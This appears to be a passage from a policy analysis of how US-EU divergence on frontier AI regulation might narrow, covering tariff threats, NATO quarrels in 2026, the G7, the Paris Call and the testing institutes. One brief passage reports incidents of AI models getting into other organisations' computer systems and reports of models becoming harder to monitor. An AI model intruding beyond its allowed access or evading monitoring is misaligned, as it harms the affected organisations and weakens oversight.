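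If Europe built more of its own AI models and relied less on American suppliers, EU rules could move closer to American ones, even as the two sides traded fewer models. When France and Germany tried to weaken the AI Act's duties for model makers in 2023, they were partly defending their own developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. If European governments spend heavily on a frontier developer, they will probably listen when it complains about the AI Office.

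### The Google fine and the tariff threat

On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million, about $1 billion, under the Digital Markets Act. The Act bars the largest platforms from favouring their own services, and the Commission found that Google had done so through its search engine and app store. The fine was well under 1 per cent of the annual revenue of Google's parent company, and the legal maximum is 10 per cent.

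Trump responded the next day by announcing an immediate investigation, predicting "a substantial TARIFF" on the EU and saying that Europe's fines on American companies would be "entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). He had in mind Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets a president impose tariffs on countries whose trade practices the government finds unreasonable or discriminatory. He needed such a law because the Supreme Court had struck down his biggest tariffs, which he had imposed under emergency powers. The day before his announcement, the White House had used Section 301 for new tariffs on more than 60 countries over goods made with forced labour.

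Little seems to have come of the threat so far. In early November, *Can Congress Narrow the Transatlantic Tech Divide?* (Echikson and Bologa, 2026) still described the investigation as something Trump had spoken about. He made a similar threat in September 2025, after a €2.95 billion fine on Google's advertising business. Section 301 requires the government to investigate, consult the other side and hear public comments before it imposes anything, so a tariff "at the earliest possible moment" could still be many months away. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but the president keeps most of his powers over trade.

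The AI Office sent its questions to developers in August and October, after Trump's tariff threat, which is fairly good evidence that the Commission has not backed down from enforcing its AI rules. Questions are easy to send, though, and the harder test will be whether the Commission fines an American developer. Trump made his threat over a fine of $1 billion, and the maximum under the AI Act for the largest companies is several times that. An official deciding between a fine of 0.2 per cent of turnover and one of 2 per cent would surely take the threat into account.

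Unlike the steel dispute, which was about tariffs from the start, the Google case began when a European regulator applied European law to a company doing business in Europe. The American president responded by threatening trade in general, linking regulation to trade without any military quarrel.

### NATO's dispute in 2026

Trump also used trade in the military quarrel that was going on at the same time. In January he announced tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his attempt to take over Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark. He dropped them within days, before they took effect. The European Parliament had meanwhile suspended its work on the trade deal the two sides had reached the previous summer, so the Europeans also let the territorial dispute affect trade.

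Most European governments then refused to join the war that the United States and Israel fought against Iran, and some refused to let American forces use their bases or airspace for attacks. Trump called NATO a "paper tiger" and repeated his threats to leave. Ivo Daalder, who in 2003 had expected Europe and the United States to drift apart and was later President Obama's ambassador to NATO, called the dispute the "worst crisis" in the alliance's history. In April he told Schultz (2026), in *Europe mulls the prospect of a NATO without the US*, that European governments had gone further than declining to help because they no longer trusted the United States. He repeated his "worst crisis" judgment to Murray (2026), in *NATO in grave danger after Iran war*, and said Moscow might see a good moment to test the alliance.

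His comparison has some merit. In 2003 Germany loudly opposed the invasion of Iraq but still let the United States use its German bases and fly over its territory. Spain in 2026 banned American forces from using bases there for the war. The American president in 2003 was not trying to acquire part of an ally's territory or suggesting that he might not defend an ally under attack. But NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said that most allies apart from Spain had largely kept to their agreements with American forces. He told Trump that some 500 American planes had taken off from Italy to support the war, a claim Italy's defence minister called "totally misleading". Both governments and the secretary general had reasons to slant their accounts, and Europe probably obstructed the war less than Trump complained and helped less than Rutte suggested.

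The NATO summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July was typical of the year. Trump began by ordering a cutoff of trade with Spain and finished by endorsing a declaration of support for Article 5, NATO's promise of mutual defence. He also gave Ukraine a licence to make Patriot missile interceptors. The Straits Times' *NATO weathers another Trump storm but braces for more after Ankara summit* (2026) reported that Europeans widely called the summit a success. But the Pentagon had already reduced the forces it would send to NATO in a crisis and was reviewing the 80,000 American troops in Europe. Plans for a summit in Albania next year are on hold, because many members think meeting less often will reduce public clashes.

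Cutting off trade with Spain would be hard. The EU is a single customs area, so Spanish goods can leave through France or Portugal, and an American tariff on Spain alone would invite retaliation from all twenty-seven members. The Bush administration did not try anything comparable against France in 2003.

Experts disagree about how long the damage will last. *The End of the Atlantic Era* (2026), from the Martens Centre, a think tank linked to Europe's centre-right parties, argues that cooperation survived earlier crises but that this one comes from a deeper difference of worldview. Kupchan, in *Why NATO and the Transatlantic Bond Will Outlast Trump*, thinks growing European defence budgets and shared interests make the alliance more likely to endure than collapse. Besch, Coşkun and colleagues (2026), in *Ahead of the Ankara Summit, NATO's Mood Has Changed*, found the allies less concerned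 with appeasing Trump than with a smooth change to an alliance led by Europe. That last view is compatible with both of the others, since NATO could survive with the United States doing much less in it.

The threats to Greenland make Daalder's ranking plausible, but there are reasons for caution. He was too pessimistic in 2003, and he spoke this time in April, in the week of the ceasefire with Iran and three months before the NATO summit in Ankara.

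### Does the separation of 2003 still hold?

Trade and security are no longer separate in the decisions Trump makes himself. He threatened tariffs to get territory and ordered a halt to trade after an argument about bases. The restraints that mattered in 2003 have also weakened. World trade rules still forbid this sort of tariff, but the WTO's appeals body has not functioned since 2019 because the United States blocks new judges, so a government that loses a case can avoid a final ruling by appealing.

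The separation has held up better in what governments have done. Trump withdrew the Greenland tariffs, the Section 301 investigation had apparently not begun by November, and in May EU negotiators agreed on legislation to carry out the trade deal that Parliament had suspended in January. The agreement on personal data has stayed in force all year. Officials kept working together on most subjects while their leaders insulted one another, much as financial regulators did in 2003, though companies now have to plan for threats being carried out. Cooperation on AI has been an exception. This autumn Washington blocked a French plan for the G7 to coordinate safety tests.

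Security and regulation were probably never separate for frontier models, which, unlike accounting standards, have military uses. Mythos finds software flaws for water companies and could find them for a hostile intelligence service, so any government that thinks about its security will care who has it. The June 2026 order would have made sense to the officials who issued it even if the alliance had been on excellent terms, though better relations might have brought the allies an earlier exemption.

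An American export control can make a European AI rule impossible to obey. The June order barred every foreign national from the two models, including the AI Office's evaluators. If the Office had demanded access, Anthropic would have had to break either American or European law, unless the Commerce Department granted a licence or the Commission agreed to wait. This conflict never arose, because Lutnick lifted the controls a month before the AI Office's powers began. Airlines faced a similar conflict over passenger records, which took years to settle.

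## Whether what repaired the alliance could narrow the gap on AI

Most of what helped the alliance recover after Iraq has a rough counterpart in AI policy, but several of the counterparts are weak. In February 2003, for example, NATO got round a French objection by moving its decision to a committee where France had no seat. In the autumn of 2026, Washington would not join France's plan to coordinate safety tests of AI models, so France needed a way round the American objection.

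### The French plan for the G7

The G7's digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May 2026, under France's presidency, and agreed to start talks on making their methods of assessing AI risk easier to compare. Their declaration also recognised that malicious people could use AI for cyberattacks or to develop chemical and biological weapons (G7, 2026). Washington was evidently willing to sign a text about dangerous models when the text committed it only to talks.

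Anne Le Hénanff, France's digital minister, told the French Senate on 4 November that she had held two ministerial meetings, in September and October, to persuade the G7 to go further and set up a high-level working group. The group would have assessed the safety of the most advanced models and exchanged information about risks and incidents, according to Κουνέλη (2026), in *Μπλόκο των ΗΠΑ στη γαλλική πρωτοβουλία για την ασφάλεια της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, summarising a Politico report. The United States refused to issue a joint statement with the other six and asked them to wait for the results of its own evaluation. After the ministers' video call on 20 October, France could publish only its own conclusions as chair.

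A White House official replied that France had proposed a body without clear responsibilities that would create needless bureaucracy. The complaint has some merit, since the network of national testing institutes was already comparing methods. But the administration objects to such bodies in general. Gold (2026) reports in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump's call in September to leave AI "exactly where it is" put him at odds even with China's leader. Before this month's G20 summit in Miami, Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* that Washington planned to press the group not to create new bodies to oversee AI. The administration would probably have rejected a more precise French proposal too.

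Le Hénanff suggested resuming the talks in December. The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027, so the group is unlikely to become more receptive to the idea. Britain will chair the G20 that year and wants to raise international AI norms there, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026).

### The Paris Call

Five days after the Senate hearing, President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting led to the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), in which policymakers, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework should build on existing ones and come with shared technical standards and testing tools. Macron summed up the promises as independent and public evaluation, better sharing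 of warnings after serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers.

France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the Paris Call, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. Google, Meta and China did not. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion, but his government didn't sign. Germany and Britain didn't sign either, so the Call doesn't even unite Europe. In September, leaders from more than twenty countries had called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI, but France did not join them, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

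CeSIA, a French group that campaigns for AI safety, complained that the Call was too weak. The companies promised outside testing and a way to shut down their models, but the signatories set no shared limits on risk, so each company still decides when a model is too dangerous to release or keep running. The EU's AI Act already requires more of the same companies, and the AI Office can enforce it. The Call could matter more in a country such as Canada, which has no comparable law.

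The change of committee worked in 2003 because the governments that agreed could supply the aircraft and missile defences that Turkey needed. In 2026 the absent government is the United States, which has authority over most of the frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic can promise to share test results with Paris or Ottawa, but the Commerce Department could restrict that with a letter, as it restricted access to two models in June. The Paris Call therefore depends on Washington tolerating it, and Bessent's presence suggests that Washington does for now.

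### The November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Many had campaigned for AI safety rules and against power-hungry data centres, and voters in ten states approved measures to halt the building of new ones. Echikson and Bologa think AI safety is one of the subjects on which Europe and the United States are most likely to converge, because Democratic leaders are already working on rules and some Republicans support them. Jim Jordan, whose House committee held a hearing on European digital law as a threat to American speech, will lose his chairmanship.

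The European Commission has renewed its push for a global agreement on AI, hoping that a weakened Trump will make one easier to reach, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, thought the new Congress could offer a way to raise the subject, though a slow one.

Congress can't conclude such an agreement, because the president conducts negotiations with other governments. Until 20 January 2029, Trump can also veto any bill Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so a Democratic AI law would need his signature or many Republican votes. Javier Carbonell, an analyst at the European Policy Centre in Brussels, warned that pressure at home might make Trump more active abroad.

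The Iraq years include a close parallel. In November 2006 Democrats won both chambers of Congress, largely because voters had turned against the war. Bush replaced Rumsfeld, but in January 2007 he announced he was sending more than 20,000 additional troops to Iraq. When Congress passed a funding bill with a timetable for withdrawal, he vetoed it, and the House failed to override him. The election changed the people around the president and the tone in Washington, but he still escalated the war.

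Trump could still change his policy. Most of the recovery after 2003 happened under the same leaders who had quarrelled, and the Bush administration became more willing to consult its allies, though it never gave up its view of the war. Trump's AI policy has already shifted this year. CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA* recounts that last spring, after Anthropic announced Mythos, the New York Times reported that the White House was considering government approval of models before release. The order Trump signed in June ruled out licensing but gave federal agencies early access to the most capable models. This brings American practice somewhat closer to Europe's, though European officials have no part in it.

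European leaders will change too. Macron leaves office in May 2027, so the Paris Call could lose its sponsor well before the United States has a new president.

### Whether safety incidents could play Afghanistan's part

The allies kept cooperating in Afghanistan during the quarrel over Iraq because they needed each other there. Germany and the Netherlands wanted help running the force in Kabul, and the United States wanted allied troops there.

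The nearest equivalent for AI is the incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' computer systems. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, argues that such incidents often cross borders and are likely to recur. The Commission has also asked the two companies about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. In their November letter, campaigners urged EU leaders to support a Canadian proposal for an international Technology Stability Board. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created after governments learned from the 2008 banking crisis that one country's failing banks could damage everyone's.

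Washington and Brussels both have reason to worry about these incidents, but European officials need information from the United States much more than American officials need it from Europe. American agencies can examine the models before release and talk to most of the developers within the United States. The Trump administration's request that the G7 wait for the American evaluation makes sense for a government that expects to learn little from its partners.

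The AI Act could make this less one-sided. The AI Office can compel developers to hand over documents, while the American arrangement is voluntary and includes no general duty to report incidents to the federal government. European officials might therefore learn about an accident that a company had not fully explained to Washington. That would give American officials a reason to exchange information, as they had when they wanted European airlines' passenger records.

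A worse incident could also push the two sides apart. When American officials became alarmed about Fable 5 in June, they barred every foreigner from it, including citizens of allied countries. Afghanistan drew in allied governments because they could send soldiers. Governments that could do little to help after an AI accident would have less to bargain with, and Washington might again treat their citizens mainly as a security risk.

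### The testing institutes

Contacts between officials have held up better than relations between ministers. The Biden administration launched a network of national AI safety institutes in November 2024. The Trump administration removed the word "safety" from the name of the American institute in 2025, and that December the network also dropped the word, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain coordinates the network, which still has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

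The American member is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI's aim in the network is to advance practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). This language is very different from that of the AI Act, but CAISI stayed in the network. It hosted the other members in San Diego in December 2025, and two months later the network published the practices for automated testing that members had agreed on and the questions they had not settled.

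The network completed its first full guidance document in time for a 2026 meeting in Seoul. According to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the guidance is for the independent evaluators who test models for developers and governments. It covers how to define a test's purpose, how to choose benchmarks, which settings and scoring rules to keep constant, and what records to keep. It also covers elicitation, which means trying to bring out the most a model can do. Elicitation matters because two testers can reach opposite conclusions about the same model if one gives it better tools or more attempts.

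Shared evaluation methods could narrow the gap without any change in the law. The Code of Practice requires outside evaluation of most new systemic-risk models, and the state laws make developers publish summaries of their risk assessments. If evaluators everywhere used the same methods, a developer could commission one set of tests and use the results in both Europe and the United States. The UN resolutions on Iraq similarly let governments agree on rebuilding the country without agreeing on whether the invasion had been right.

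The guidance is about methods, though, while Le Hénanff's group would have shared findings about particular models and incidents. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about how they test, but would still withhold sensitive details, such as the material used to test for knowledge of weapons. CAISI also has no power to accept a European test in place of an American one, because no federal law requires a test. The American and European drug regulators could agree in 2017 to rely on each other's factory inspections because both had a legal duty to inspect.

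Washington seems to accept cooperation as long as it stays technical. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the United States took part at working level in an international dialogue on AI governance in the summer of 2026, represented by a White House science adviser. A few months later it rejected the French group, which was proposed as a high-level body. NATO also worked at two levels in February 2003, when planners prepared to take over in Kabul while ambassadors argued about Turkey. But those planners were preparing an operation that their governments had already approved.

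### What Germans and Americans think

European and American voters are much closer in their attitudes to AI than they were on Iraq. Roughly seven in ten Americans supported the invasion in polls taken as it began, while a large majority of people in the EU had opposed an attack without UN backing.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 Ipsos survey of 9,000 people, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Germany, France, Britain, Italy and Spain. Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale, from analysing satellite images to an automatic defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The automatic system was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain, at 3.89.

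Differences between countries accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in support for military use of AI, and differences between people in the same country accounted for the rest. The strongest predictor of support was how beneficial people thought AI was for society. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, which surprised the researchers. One of their explanations is that people who think AI is powerful and dangerous may also think their country needs it.

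At the conference that Gundani-Charumbira summarises, Jungherr said that his institute's results on military and police uses contradicted the usual idea of fearful Germans and enthusiastic Americans. He did find that Germans were less convinced than Americans that technology brings a country wealth, influence and security. He thought the gap between elites and everyone else was more important, and described Washington's enthusiasm for AI as led by industry.

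These results don't show that Germans and Americans want the same law. The survey asked about soldiers' and police officers' use of AI, and someone can approve of AI in satellite analysis while wanting strict testing of chatbots, or the reverse. CeSIA says that people in every G7 country find the current legal framework inadequate, which is more relevant, but CeSIA campaigns for stricter rules. The American elections are also some evidence that voters there want more regulation, though those voters were concerned about electricity prices and data centres too.

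Even if Europeans and Americans held the same views on AI, their rules might still differ, because governments don't always follow public opinion. Governments resumed cooperation after 2003 while European opinion of American leadership was still falling, and several European governments had backed Washington in 2003 against the wishes of most of their voters. Public opinion does affect how much a politician would risk by agreeing. An American president who accepted European-style testing would probably have less to fear from voters than a German chancellor would have had for sending troops to Iraq.

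### Changing a policy and changing a statute

A leader can reverse a foreign policy almost alone, as Spain's new prime minister did over Iraq in 2004. American AI policy has been just as easy to reverse. In October 2023 Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests to the government, which brought American rules fairly close to those the EU was finishing. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The EU's AI Act, which had come into force less than six months earlier, remained in force.

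Only the Commission can propose an amendment to the Act, though Parliament and the national governments can ask it to. Parliament and the governments must then approve the same text, the governments by a qualified majority. Four governments representing more than 35 per cent of the EU's population can block it. The governments must be unanimous to change the proposal in a way that the Commission opposes.

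No European leader, however friendly to Washington, can narrow the gap alone. A new French president or German chancellor would have only one of twenty-seven votes on EU rules, and a new American president would have no vote on them.

Some important decisions don't go through this procedure. The Commission can change the computing threshold for systemic-risk models through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the national governments object within a few months. Raising the threshold to the level in the American state laws would mainly relieve smaller developers. The AI Office can also revise the Code of Practice with the industry, and the Commission decides which companies to investigate and how hard to press them. Better relations with Washington could affect all of these decisions without any amendment to the Act.

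### The amendment Europe has already made

The Digital Omnibus is the best evidence that the Act can change. EU legislators amended the Act within months, before some of its main provisions had applied. Joseph Dunne, the public policy scholar who spoke alongside Jungherr, saw the Omnibus as a sign that Brussels is adapting.

But the conditions were unusually favourable. Many European companies were not ready for an approaching deadline, and postponing it helped them without requiring supporters of the Act to abandon its aims. The companies that wanted the change employed voters in every member state. American companies and the White House disliked the duties for frontier models, but legislators left those duties unchanged when they could have relaxed them.

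A similar change for frontier models would need European backers. Mistral might be one, and more will appear if governments spend heavily on their own developers. Most of the companies that would benefit now are American, and after this year's incidents a member of the European Parliament would have trouble explaining a vote for less testing. In their November letter, the campaigners asked for full enforcement, up to fines and withdrawal of models from the market. The Omnibus shows that the procedure can be quick when Europeans want something, but it is much weaker evidence that legislators would use the procedure to settle a quarrel with Washington.

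The United States could close the gap sooner than Europe could, because it has no federal frontier AI law to repeal. Congress could pass one with testing and reporting duties like Europe's, and a later president could neglect to enforce it but could not revoke it in a day. A weak federal law that overrode the states would be just as hard to undo. If Trump signed such a law before 2029, a successor who wanted to cooperate with Europe might still need 60 Senate votes to change it.
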